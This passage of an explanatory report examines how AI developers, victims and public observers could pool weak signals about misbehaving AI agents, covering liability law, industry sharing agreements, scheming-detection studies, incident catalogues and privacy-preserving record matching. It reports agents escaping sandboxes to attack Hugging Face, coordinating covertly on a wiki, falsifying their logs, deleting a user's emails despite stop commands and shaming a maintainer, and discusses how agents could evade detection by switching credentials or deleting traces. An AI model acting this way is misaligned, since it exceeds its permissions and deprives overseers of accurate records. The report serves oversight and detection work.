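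The finance model would be easiest for AI companies to trust, but the fees could keep out a university library or a volunteer wiki. A center close to the regulator can reach a whole industry, as long as members believe the separation is real. A 2015 executive order, reproduced in Justia's *Promoting Private Sector Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2015), encouraged organizations to form voluntarily for sharing information, so that companies and agencies could respond together in near real time. Their members can come from different industries, which helps in tracking agents that move from a package host to a library in a weekend.

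Membership alone does not make companies contribute. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) uses an economic model to show that sharing can lower every firm's security costs. In the model, however, each firm will try to rely on the others' efforts unless it has some further incentive. A center could provide that incentive by giving priority to members that contribute, although withholding an urgent warning from the rest would be hard to defend.

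### Liability and antitrust protection

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the main legal protection for US companies that share threat data. It bars lawsuits over monitoring or sharing that follows its rules, which include removing personal information irrelevant to the threat. Competitors can exchange threat data under the act without breaking antitrust law, as long as they do not use the exchange to fix prices. Information shared with the government under the act is exempt from public records requests, and regulators may not use it to take action against the sender's lawful activities.

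The protection covers "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. The stolen credentials in the Hugging Face attack, and the hostname that linked the two companies, would probably qualify. Anomalous activity can also qualify if it appears to indicate a security weakness. It is much less clear whether the act covers a transcript in which an agent discusses how to satisfy a scorer, or harmless-looking posts on an open wiki, so a careful lawyer might advise against sharing them. The act also does not excuse the underlying event. A company whose agents broke into someone else's server could share the technical traces safely and still be sued over the break-in.

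As of early December 2026, these protections were due to expire on December 11 unless Congress acted, and the act had already lapsed a handful of times in two years, according to Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending*. A House bill introduced on December 8 would extend it to March 19. Industry wants protection through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) traced the delay to Senator Rand Paul, the committee chairman, who insists on adding a provision about speech. Paul gives up the chair when Democrats take control in January, so a longer renewal may become easier. Until one passes, a pooling body cannot promise members that next month's reports will have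 the same protection as today's.

Legal protection also has a limited effect on reporting. In *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015*, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (2024) found that the number of indicators shared through the government's automated exchange fell 93% between 2020 and 2022, although the act was in force throughout. Much of the decline occurred because one large federal contributor withdrew, so it shows how heavily a voluntary exchange can depend on one member, not that companies lost interest.

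McGregor's concern about court-ordered disclosure needs a different remedy, like the one used in US medicine. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of a medical error to an approved safety organization, and a patient's lawyer generally cannot obtain that analysis, although the original medical records remain available. An AI law could protect a company's report and working notes in the same way, while leaving the agents' logs open to courts and victims.

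### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI developers already have one private channel. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary sharing agreement. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can exchange three kinds of information:

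- vulnerabilities in models, such as ways around their safeguards;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or manipulate them;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including the ability to act autonomously.

Recipients may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving threat detection or testing models. This limit and the narrow scope help protect trade secrets and keep six competitors within antitrust law. The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete security improvements at member companies, but gives no figures.

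The agreement is poorly suited to coordinated misbehavior. Its definition of threats concerns attacks on models, but in the Hugging Face case the models were the attackers. OpenAI's May sighting could have counted as evidence of autonomy if someone had recognized it as such. The listed participants did not include Hugging Face, Modal, or the owner of a small wiki. OpenAI and Anthropic both belonged, but Anthropic began its look-back only after OpenAI's public announcement.

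The Forum argues that reporting of anomalies and near misses should be voluntary. It believes a broad legal duty would bury important reports under trivial ones and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part in voluntary reporting can trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum has an interest in this conclusion because it represents the companies that such a duty would bind, but banks' experience with reporting suspicious transactions independently supports its argument about trivial reports.

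### The White House: from threats to protection

The federal position on disclosure changed within five weeks. In October the Super Intelligence Force backed its demand for immediate disclosure by threatening unspecified consequences. At its first formal meeting, on October 15, it began 120 days of work that will end in mid-February 2027. It assigned Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, a reporting system meant to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. According to Stan, no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting, so it gave the demand no new legal basis.

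The task force changed its approach on November 12, when its officials advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months because the old standards for punishing companies over cyber incidents might discourage them from sharing information, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). A White House memo of December 7 went further and instructed agencies to "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing", as quoted in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026). According to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026), the memo also covers incidents that companies have no duty to disclose, but companies must still fix the weaknesses they report.

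These steps address only part of the risk. A memo to federal agencies cannot stop California's suit or a claim by a private victim. The protection may also end before a company knows whether it will need it. For example, a report sent in 2026 could become evidence in a 2028 investigation. It is also unclear whether agencies will treat a developer whose agents attacked someone else as generously as they treat a victim.

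Companies may also doubt that the recipient is neutral. The federal center that sets AI standards, CAISSI, is formally an independent part of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Even if nobody misuses a report, the recipient is close to people who can punish the sender, much as in the arrangement pilots distrusted in 1975.

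### Mandatory, voluntary or mixed

The case for mandatory reporting is that a developer whose agents have misbehaved often has the only records that explain the event, but also has the most to lose from reporting it. A Reuters article in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), noted that AI firms often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after outside researchers had found them. A duty to report, backed by a real penalty, might have led to earlier disclosure. It would also prevent a careful company from looking worse than a rival that keeps quiet.

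A mandatory scheme would miss events below its threshold and organizations outside its scope. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points to a large gap in rules for frontier developers, which would not cover someone who ran an AI-powered computer worm at home. The first reports would have to come from the worm's victims. In June, University of Toronto researchers showed that openly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts as it spreads.

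Voluntary reporting works better for observations that nobody could have defined in advance. A pilot can tell NASA that a runway sign is confusing without deciding whether it broke a rule, and a librarian could report odd links in the same way. But a voluntary scheme would miss the companies with the most to hide, and the pooling body could not tell whether a member that reported nothing had looked. The scheme may also collapse when one large contributor leaves.

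A mixed scheme is the most promising, but if confidential reports carry immunity, a company could report a serious incident confidentially and then claim protection from the consequences. The law can prevent this by protecting only the report, so that the company must still meet any mandatory deadline and investigators can still use evidence they obtain elsewhere. The Forum has the opposite worry, also reasonable, that sharing an oddity will trigger a legal duty. Where several weak signals amount to an incident only when combined, the deadline could start when the pooling body tells the developer about the match, rather than when the developer sent its first report.

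Such a scheme needs a recipient without enforcement powers, a form that takes minutes to complete, and a prompt reply telling each sender whether its report matched another. Outside auditors could check whether a developer was withholding cases. According to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), the task force and company leaders have set an end-of-December deadline for hiring external safety auditors, although the accord behind it is not binding. For now, companies decide how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta observe in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

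Even a well-designed mixed scheme would receive no report from an organization that did not recognize its anomaly. The teacher with the chemistry wiki had no legal duty to report the agents' edits and little to fear from doing so. But the edits were public, so an investigator could find them without a report.

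## Collecting signals from public sources

Outsiders slowly found the agents on the German wiki, mostly from public pages. According to tbreak, agents first tried to edit a group of German-language wikis on May 11, 2026, and first succeeded on May 24. Von Arx and colleagues published their discovery on September 4, 103 days after the first successful edit. The search sped up once people knew what to look for. A news report carried by Euronext the following week said that Von Arx's group had found credible signs of agents on 23 more sites. A retired software developer hosted six of the affected wikis and could have compared their logs if he had had a reason to.

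### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Loss of Control Observatory looks for evidence of AI misbehavior that users have posted online. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from AISI. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe its method and first results in *Scheming in the wild*. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's users or developers did not intend, and they also count related behavior, such as openly ignoring an instruction. Their evidence is mostly transcripts, shared as screenshots or as links to chats with an AI system.

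1. A program searched X for posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or a shocked reaction, and included an image or a chat link. It collected 3,391,950 posts from October 12, 2025, to March 12, 2026.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant and kept borderline ones. This left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Its instructions were to choose the lower score when uncertain and to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. At 5 or above, scheming-related behavior had to be a more plausible explanation than a mundane one. Only 895 posts scored that high.
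4. Software grouped posts about the same event, and the researchers reviewed 14 widely shared cases by hand. The result was 698 separate incidents.

To check Claude's scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and Claude's agreement with their consensus was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is a good result, but 52 hand-picked posts are not enough to detect a rare error. If Claude wrongly accepted one in every 1,000 of the filtered posts, about 183 of the 895 would be false. The researchers also read the highest-scoring cases, but 516 of the 698 incidents had the minimum score of 5. The only incident that scored 8 involved an agent that published a blog post shaming a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

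The method depends on users noticing problems and posting about them. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the 2026 cases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no user to post a screenshot, and the Observatory excludes behavior during tests anyway. Its grouping software could also hide coordination. It merges similarly worded posts that describe the same product doing the same kind of thing within 60 days. This removes retellings of one story, but it could also merge reports from two victims of one campaign into a single incident.

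### Whether the rising count means more misbehavior

The Observatory found 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, a 4.9-fold rise. More posting explains part of the rise, since the number of posts that passed the first filter grew 1.7-fold, but the share of those posts that counted as incidents also grew about 2.9-fold. False positives would probably have grown roughly in line with the filtered posts, so they cannot easily explain the whole rise. General discontent with AI cannot easily explain it either, since posts combining AI with a negative reaction rose only 1.3-fold.

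Growth in the use of agents might explain the rest of the rise. Several companies released more capable agents during those months. If use among people who post on X also grew 4.9-fold, the risk per session did not change. Shaffer Shane and colleagues have no usage figures, and they acknowledge that wider use or new reporting habits could account for the rise.

Stimulated reporting, which drug regulators have methods for detecting, is harder to rule out. In late February 2026, an agent tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, despite her commands to stop. The Observatory would count that story once, however often people repeated it. But a user who read it and posted a screenshot of a similar problem would add a new incident that might otherwise have gone unreported. Comparing the count with general complaints about AI does not correct for this, because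 such a story encourages the detailed posts that score highly.

The later figures do not show a steady rise either. DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026) gives 158 incidents for June, 306 for July, and a total of 1,664 by August 9. July averaged 9.9 incidents a day, almost double June's 5.3 but about the same as the 10.0 a day in February and early March. Unless the Observatory changed its method, the daily count fell by about half between early March and June, although agent use is unlikely to have fallen that much.

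Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the attack in July. In the 30 days to August 7, the Observatory recorded an average of 11.3 incidents a day, or about 339. Since the whole of July had 306, the first seven days of August must have had about 33 more than the first eight days of July. The rate was therefore higher after the disclosures than before them, which could be because the disclosures stimulated reporting or because misbehavior really increased.

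Google Flu Trends showed how inaccurate such a count can become. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate flu levels from 45 search terms whose past use had closely matched doctors' reports. Its estimates came out a week or two before those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). But it underestimated the first wave of swine flu in 2009, and in early 2013 its estimate of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. The paper attributed the errors partly to Google's changes to its search service, which altered what people typed. News about a bad flu season may also have led healthy people to search. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

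Lazer's team found that combining the searches with slightly older CDC data worked better than either alone. The Observatory's equivalent of the CDC data would be developers' own counts of misbehavior per thousand sessions. Without those counts, the Observatory's totals are a poor measure of how common misbehavior is, although each transcript can still be a useful lead.

### Looking for the agents' own traces

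Investigators can also search for agents directly using open-source intelligence, which is the collection and analysis of publicly available information. They can search wikis and code repositories for distinctive strings, or check public records of website certificates and of the servers that domain names have pointed to. In a study published on June 23, 2026, Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in security, open-source investigation and AI safety, and rated 12 kinds of trace by how feasible each is to collect and how much it reveals.

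Two kinds of signal rated high on both counts. One was transcripts posted by users, which the Observatory uses as its source material. The other was output out of proportion to the task, such as when an agent does far more than anyone asked or uses very sophisticated methods for a trivial goal. The attack on Hugging Face fits this description well, although the company could not see how trivial the agents' goal was.

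Other valuable traces are harder to collect. According to Bollinger and colleagues, the most reliable detection point is traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most advanced models, because an agent must contact its model at each step of its reasoning. Volunteers cannot see that traffic, though the cloud companies can. Bollinger and colleagues gave their lowest rating to nonstop, inhumanly fast activity because it is easy to mimic. Even so, speed was one of the clues that helped expose the agents on the German wiki.

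Bollinger and colleagues conclude that public sources alone cannot "detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence", because many of the most revealing records are private. They based their ratings on expert judgment and had no confirmed case to test them on. The wiki supports their conclusion about real-time detection, since agents had been posting there for a month when the study came out and nobody had publicly reported them.

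Outbreak reporting gives more reason for optimism. ProMED, an email list founded in 1994, circulates reports of possible outbreaks after expert moderators have reviewed them. On February 10, 2003, it carried a question from a doctor who had indirectly heard a claim from an online chat room that hospitals in Guangzhou had closed and people were dying. The next day China told the WHO of 305 cases of the disease later named SARS, which had been spreading since November. The doctor gave no diagnosis and could easily have been passing on a false rumor, but asked whether anyone knew more. The engineer in the invoice case could ask a similar list whether anyone else had seen "invsync-k7".

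A second service, HealthMap, automatically gathers news and other online reports. On December 30, 2019, it issued an alert about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, a day before the city's health commission announced 27 cases, but rated the alert only 3 out of 5 for seriousness. ProMED sent a fuller message about half an hour later, after an editor had spent several hours looking for confirmation. Having an editor who understood the report mattered more than sending an alert half an hour sooner.

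A list for reports about AI agents would need moderators like ProMED's, partly because anyone can write a fake message in an agent's style. Unlike the diseases ProMED tracks, agents with web access could read a public warning and switch from the string it lists to another, so the moderators might have to send some details privately.

### Public catalogues of incidents

Three catalogues collect cases that others have already described. Human editors maintain the AI Incident Database, while the OECD's monitor uses software to sort news articles. The OECD's monitor had about 18,700 entries by the end of October. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, and scores each for how far the agent overstepped and how much it deceived.

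| Catalogue | Source of entries | Delay | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News reports, company statements and submissions | 11 days from the Hugging Face attack to its entry; years for some events | Technical problems without visible harm; subjects the editors have not yet researched |
| OECD monitor | News articles | 4 days from Hugging Face's disclosure to the first entry | Events no news outlet covers; mistakes in machine-written summaries |
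| METR's catalogue | 18 cases from METR's own tests, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models, 3 from OpenAI, 2 from companies that stayed anonymous | Depends largely on when companies publish | Cases that companies missed or kept private |

None of the catalogues measures how often agents misbehave. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added from May to July, only 11 of them in its group for agents and cybersecurity. Many others concern Kosovo because Atherton, the editor, decided to look for older cases there. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as rates. The batch also includes the attempt to delete Yue's emails, which the database added more than two months after it happened. The Observatory's study, whose collection ended on March 12, already included what appears to be the same case.

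Anthropic may likewise appear so often in METR's catalogue because it publishes so much. METR found that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases, but METR could not rule out much worse cases that companies had missed or not disclosed. Its investigators later found that agents had falsified their logs in the Hugging Face case.

The AI Incident Database is the best of the three at keeping related reports together. Its *Incident 1604* (2026) combines 12 reports on the Hugging Face attack with dated notes from the editors. One note describes nearly a million shortened links that the agents created between July 9 and 13, which a link-shortening service might have noticed. But the editors could group these reports because OpenAI had already announced whose agents were responsible. Readers can also group entries by developer, but this would not separate one group of OpenAI's agents from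 another.

The OECD's software both duplicated events and merged separate ones. Between July 20 and August 6 it created at least eight entries about the same attack and its aftermath, starting with OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), so counting entries would have overstated the number of attacks. Later, OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) combined incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) attributed the wiki posts and the Hugging Face attack to the same agents. Researchers quoted by Fortune (2026) believe these were different groups, because the wiki agents had permission to use the web and the attackers had to break out of a sandbox.

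The monitor's dates are also unreliable, which matters because timing is one way to connect events. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places the wiki activity in spring 2024, two years before it happened. The monitor also filed a news story about the Observatory's July total as a single incident, in OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*.

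METR scores its cases one at a time, and the published accounts of them often contain little detail, so a reader would have trouble telling whether two cases involved the same agents. A catalogue meant to reveal coordination would need to record account names, hostnames and exact times, and keep the original reports so that an analyst could separate any that were merged by mistake. Even then, it would include the three observations in the invoice case only if somebody had published them.

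## Matching reports that concern the same actor

In the invoice case, all three organizations could send accurate reports, but the pooling body would be unable to connect those reports if they described the oddities in general terms and left out the string "invsync-k7". None of the organizations would know that the string mattered. A report therefore has to include details before anyone knows whether they matter, while staying short enough for a busy librarian to fill in.

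### The smallest useful report

Eight fields are enough to compare two reports. The table gives their values for the firm that hosts software packages, alongside the information recommended in two published proposals. Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in a report from what developers should keep for investigators. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report on a security incident involving an agent should contain.

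| Field | The package host's entry | Ezell and colleagues | Pustozerova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Saturday 02:14:07 to Sunday 19:40:51 UTC | Timestamps, in the logs developers keep | No separate entry |
| Model and version | Unknown | Exact model and system version | The agents involved and their functions |
| Agent or account identifier | None recognized; ten of the requested names attached in full | User and session identifiers, in the logs developers keep | Agent identity and chain of delegation |
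| Systems touched | Public package index | Tools, and the services they reach | Tools used, and actions on the operating system |
| Credentials and hostnames seen | No login; three source addresses | How the agent gained access, in the logs developers keep | Authentication tokens |
| Behavior observed | 400 requests for packages that do not exist | Redacted activity logs | All messages, reasoning and tool calls |
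| Local explanation | A customer's broken build script; nobody has asked the customer | No entry | No entry |
| Where the logs are | Web server, which deletes them after 30 days | Advice on how long to keep logs | Advice on tamper-resistant storage |

Both proposals cover far more than these fields because they are meant to explain why an agent failed, and usually only whoever runs the agent can supply that information. Pustozerova and colleagues go further than Ezell's group on what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, who delegated the task to it, and what it exchanged with other agents. Those records could confirm coordination, but the package host has none of them. The short report should come first, and the pooling body can request the longer list from a developer once it has a match.

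Reports should give times in a common standard, normally UTC. A freight company in Chicago that writes "11 p.m. Sunday" and a library in Berlin that writes "6 a.m. Monday" may be describing the same minute. Senders should copy account names, file names and addresses exactly, because a paraphrase such as "garbled package names" removes the string needed to match one report with another.

Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template with two features worth borrowing. Senders mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, so a guess about the model would not be mistaken for a fact. The receiving body gives each first report a number that senders cite in later updates, so that it doesn't count an update as a second sighting.

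The last field matters because organizations delete their logs. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing. The EU AI Act requires some systems' logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even this may be too short to recognize a slow compromise. If OpenAI had kept the log of its first sighting of its agents' notes for only 30 days, the log would have been gone by the time the company made the connection with Hugging Face. When the pooling body acknowledges a report, it should ask the sender to keep the logs longer.

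### Recording explanations, including rejected ones

The pooling body needs the local explanation for each report because a match between reports can refute it. In the invoice case, the three reports share a string, so at most one of their harmless explanations can be complete, and probably none is.

Senders should also list the explanations they rejected, and why. If the freight company's administrator has asked every colleague about the account and all of them deny creating it, the next analyst doesn't need to ask again. If one colleague was on vacation and couldn't be asked, the entry should include that, so the next analyst knows whom to check with. Over time, such entries would show how often "probably a colleague" is correct.

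Reports should keep explanations in a separate field. Sidhu's group asks reporters to describe observable behavior first, without causes. Matching software should ignore the explanation field, because otherwise any two reports that were explained as spam would look related.

### How much an agreement is worth

Statisticians have long faced a similar problem with census and medical files, where two records may or may not describe the same person. Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), gave the standard solution. For each feature on which two records agree, the analyst estimates *m*, the chance of agreement if they concern the same person, and *u*, the chance if they do not. The weight of the agreement is:

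weight = log₂(*m* ÷ *u*)

Each additional point of weight doubles the odds of a match. With invented but reasonable values for reports about agents:

| Feature | *m*, same actor | *u*, different actors | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same credential | 0.6 | 0.000001 | 19.2 |
| Same week | 0.8 | 0.05 | 4.0 |
| Same model | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

The credential's weight comes almost entirely from its rarity. It would take nine independent agreements as weak as "same model" to equal that weight. Fellegi and Sunter noted that rarer surnames likewise carry more weight. If 5% of reports mention an account called "admin", a match on that name adds about 3.6 points.

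Whether a weight is large enough depends on how many pairs there are to compare. A body with 10,000 reports has about 50 million pairs. Suppose only 50 of them concern the same actor:

| Pairs that agree on | Same actor, out of 50 | Different actors, out of about 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Week and model | 36 | 500,000 |
| Credential | 30 | 50 |
| Credential, week and model | 22 | 0.5 |

A search by week and model would return 36 real pairs among half a million false ones. Matching on a credential narrows the field to 80 pairs. Week and model then become useful, because nearly every pair that agrees on all three features is real. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to free record-linkage software, does the same calculation by starting from the prior odds. Here those are 1 to a million, or −19.9 points. Adding the three weights brings the total to 5.4 points, or odds of about 43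 to 1 that the pair is real.

Disagreements also affect a pair's score, through the ratio (1 − *m*) ÷ (1 − *u*). A pair loses 3 points if the models differ but only 1.3 if the credentials differ, because one group of agents often uses several credentials.

Fellegi and Sunter's method sorts pairs of records into links, non-links and possible links, and a person has to examine the possible links. For chosen error rates, their rule leaves as few possible links as it can. A pooling body could give the possible links to its analysts, and treat a link as grounds for the "probable" grade after checking for a shared cause.

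Adding the weights assumes that features agree independently. Reports that share a model will often also share a developer, a cloud provider and a set of tools, and adding four weights for one fact would exaggerate the evidence. The value of *u* also depends on how widely an identifier circulates. If a leaked credential, like those OpenAI and Hugging Face compared on July 20, turned up in one in 1,000 unrelated pairs of reports, its weight would fall from 19.2 to 9.2.

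### Duplicates in drug safety databases

The largest working example of such matching is in VigiBase, the WHO's database of suspected drug side effects, which held 44 million reports from 160 countries in January 2026. A doctor, a patient and a manufacturer may all report the same reaction, and an update may arrive without the original report's number. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the database's operators look for these duplicates.

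Their software compares only pairs that share at least one drug and one broad category of reaction. It adds more points for a match on a rare drug than on a common one like paracetamol, subtracts points for mismatches, and leaves the score unchanged when information is missing. It also extracts dates from the written narratives and gives partial credit for dates a few days apart. It ignores January 1, which some organizations used to enter when they did not know the day. The system in routine use compares about a billion pairs a second on one large machine, so computing power is not an obstacle.

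Matching reports accurately is harder. A medical doctor checked 100 pairs of drug reports flagged by the new method and found that 54 were real duplicates, compared with 41 for the older method. On several sets of known duplicates, the new method found between 40% and 86% of the pairs. In a preliminary check, even reports with matching report numbers were duplicates only about 76% of the time, partly because different organizations use the same plain numbers. Agents and their operators also reuse generic names like "test" and "backup", so an exact name match does not prove that two reports concern the same actor.

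The older method did worst where local habits differed from the world average. In one African country it flagged 42,933 pairs, and none of the 15 that the doctor checked was a real duplicate. It had treated drugs that were common there as rare because they were rare globally. The new method uses each country's own reporting rates. It flagged 409 pairs, and 6 of the 15 checked were real duplicates. A pooling body could make the older method's mistake with two hospitals that rent agents from the same vendor. A shared model may add 2.2 points to the match score for reports from unrelated organizations, but it should add nothing when the vendor's customers all use that model.

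For AI agents, the body must also distinguish two reports of the same event from two separate sightings of the same actor. If the package host and its cloud provider both report the same 400 requests, the body should count one event. If the package host and the library report the same string, they have seen one actor in two places, and the body should count both sightings. The time and the systems touched usually show which kind of match it is. In either case, the body should link the reports without merging them, so that an analyst can undo a mistake.

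### Comparing identifiers without revealing them

Some organizations will not share a hostname or a list of network addresses. They can instead send a *hash*, a fixed-length code that software computes from the text. Identical text produces identical hashes, and nobody can run the computation backward. But anyone can hash every likely text and look for a match. The FTC warns that such guessing easily reverses hashes of phone numbers, email addresses and network addresses. The older and still common type of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, which one good graphics card can hash in seconds. Guessing might also reveal an account name like "invsync-k7", though not a long random password.

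A *keyed hash* mixes a secret key into the computation, so people without the key cannot test guesses about what was hashed. If the members hold the key and the pooling body does not, the body can match hashes but cannot test guesses about them. But every member still can, and one dishonest member or one stolen key exposes everyone's reports.

*Private set intersection* avoids the shared key. Two parties find the items on both their lists and learn nothing about the rest except how many there are. Suppose the library had kept its strange links. It and the package host could proceed as follows, using small numbers for illustration:

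1. Both turn each string into a number by the same public method. "invsync-k7" becomes 5.
2. Each picks a secret key, 3 for the package host and 7 for the library. Each raises its numbers to the power of its own key and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101.
3. They exchange the results.
4. Each applies its own key to the numbers it received, in the same way.
5. They compare the numbers that have now been through both keys.

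| Holder and string | Starting number | After the holder's key | After both keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package host, "invsync-k7" | 5 | 24 | **16** |
| Package host, "nightly-build" | 11 | 18 | 48 |
| Library, "invsync-k7" | 5 | 52 | **16** |
| Library, "free-prizes" | 30 | 47 | 96 |

The two copies of "invsync-k7" both end at 16 because the order of the keys doesn't matter, since (5³)⁷ equals (5⁷)³. The library receives only 24 and 18 from the package host, and cannot recover the other name without the host's key. Anyone could break this toy version by trying every key, but real systems use numbers so large that this is impractical. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) uses the same principle to join two organizations' records about the same people.

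*Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) describes a method for more than two parties that reveals only the network addresses seen by at least a set number of institutions. Suppose that number is three. For each address, the institutions' software uses a secret key to define a parabola through the origin, and each institution that has seen the address contributes one point on it. A central collector then tests points in groups of three. The curve through three points always passes through the origin if they come from the same address, and almost never does otherwise. Infinitely many parabolas pass through any two points, so two points reveal nothing.

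Arpaci and colleagues tested the method on logs from a Canadian program in which 106 research and educational institutions currently send their records in readable form. The method took 170 seconds for 33 institutions with up to 144,045 addresses each. The best earlier method would have taken days.

These methods find only exact matches. The package host's garbled names each contained "invsync-k7" among other characters, so comparing whole names would have found nothing. The parties would first have to cut their strings into overlapping pieces of, say, ten characters. For 400 names of 60 characters each, that makes about 20,000 pieces, well within what the Canadian test handled.

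More seriously, a member can add invented items to its list to find out whether others hold them. Someone running misbehaving agents could use this to learn whether anyone had noticed the agents' credentials. In *Compact and Malicious Private Set Intersection for Small Sets*, Rosulek and Trieu present a fast protocol for lists of up to 500 items that resists participants who break its rules. But Arpaci and colleagues point out that such protections do not stop a participant from lying about its list. The pooling body could limit the number of items per member and ask for the log entry behind any match.

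Sharing an identifier openly is simpler when it belongs to the agents and reveals nothing about the reporter. Private comparison is most useful between developers and victims. A developer could enter all its internal hostnames and a victim could enter every hostname in its attack logs, and neither would disclose the hostnames that did not match.

### Existing formats and handling rules

Computer emergency teams already have standard ways to write, send and label technical reports. One is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a format that software can read. It has separate objects for things such as observations, organizations and campaigns, and for the relationships between them. Weak signals fit its "observed data" object, which records what someone saw, when and how many times, without classifying it as malicious. STIX also has a "sighting" object whose count can be zero, so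 an organization that searched for "invsync-k7" and found nothing could report that. Such reports would help supply the denominator.

The 2021 version of STIX has no object for an AI agent, its model version or its chain of delegation, but it allows extensions. A pooling body could define these objects once and keep its reports readable by existing security software. TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is the companion protocol for sending the reports. A server holds collections of them, and each member's software can add reports or fetch new ones. A small library would need a web form that converts its entries to STIX automatically.

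The Traffic Light Protocol is a set of labels for how widely recipients may share information. RED limits sharing to the individual recipients, AMBER+STRICT to their organization, AMBER to their organization and its clients, and GREEN to the wider security community. CLEAR sets no limit. The labels are not legally binding and work only if people respect them.

If the freight company marks its whole report RED, the pooling body can find the match but is not allowed to tell the package host. Senders should therefore label each field separately, marking their own name RED and the agents' account name AMBER or GREEN. Working passwords need stricter treatment because a recipient could use them.

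### Agents without lasting names, and logs that may be false

Record linkage works well for people because names and birth dates rarely change. An AI agent, however, may exist for a single task, and dozens of agents may use one account. In AISI's tests, later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. A shared account therefore links two reports to the same resource, but the "actor" may be a group of agents, or a series of agents that never ran at the same time.

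Developers could give each agent a lasting identifier and record whose permissions it was using, as Pustozerova and colleagues recommend. This would help match reports about agents that stay within their permissions, but an agent that logs in with a stolen password will appear under its victim's identity.

Agents can also change credentials between targets. If they did so often enough to cut *m* from 0.6 to 0.06, a shared credential would still be worth 15.9 points, but only 3 of the 50 real pairs would share one instead of 30. This would hide most matches without making the remaining ones much less convincing. The body would need features that are harder to change, such as an unusual sequence of actions.

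Missing logs are another problem. Barrett's team gives a missing field no weight, which is sensible when people forget to fill it in. The Australian Bureau of Statistics instead calculates a separate weight for missing information. That would be better for AI agents if those that misbehave are more likely to delete their traces, but estimating the weight requires a collection of confirmed cases.

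Finally, an agent may have altered the records it left, as some of OpenAI's did when they falsified transcripts. Pustozerova and colleagues add that an attacker who knows the reporting scheme could design an attack that does not show up in its reports. One defense is to include in each log entry a hash of the previous one, which makes any later change visible. If the operator also sends the latest hash to the pooling body every day, nobody can rewrite the whole log undetected. Neither step helps if the entry was false when the agent wrote it.

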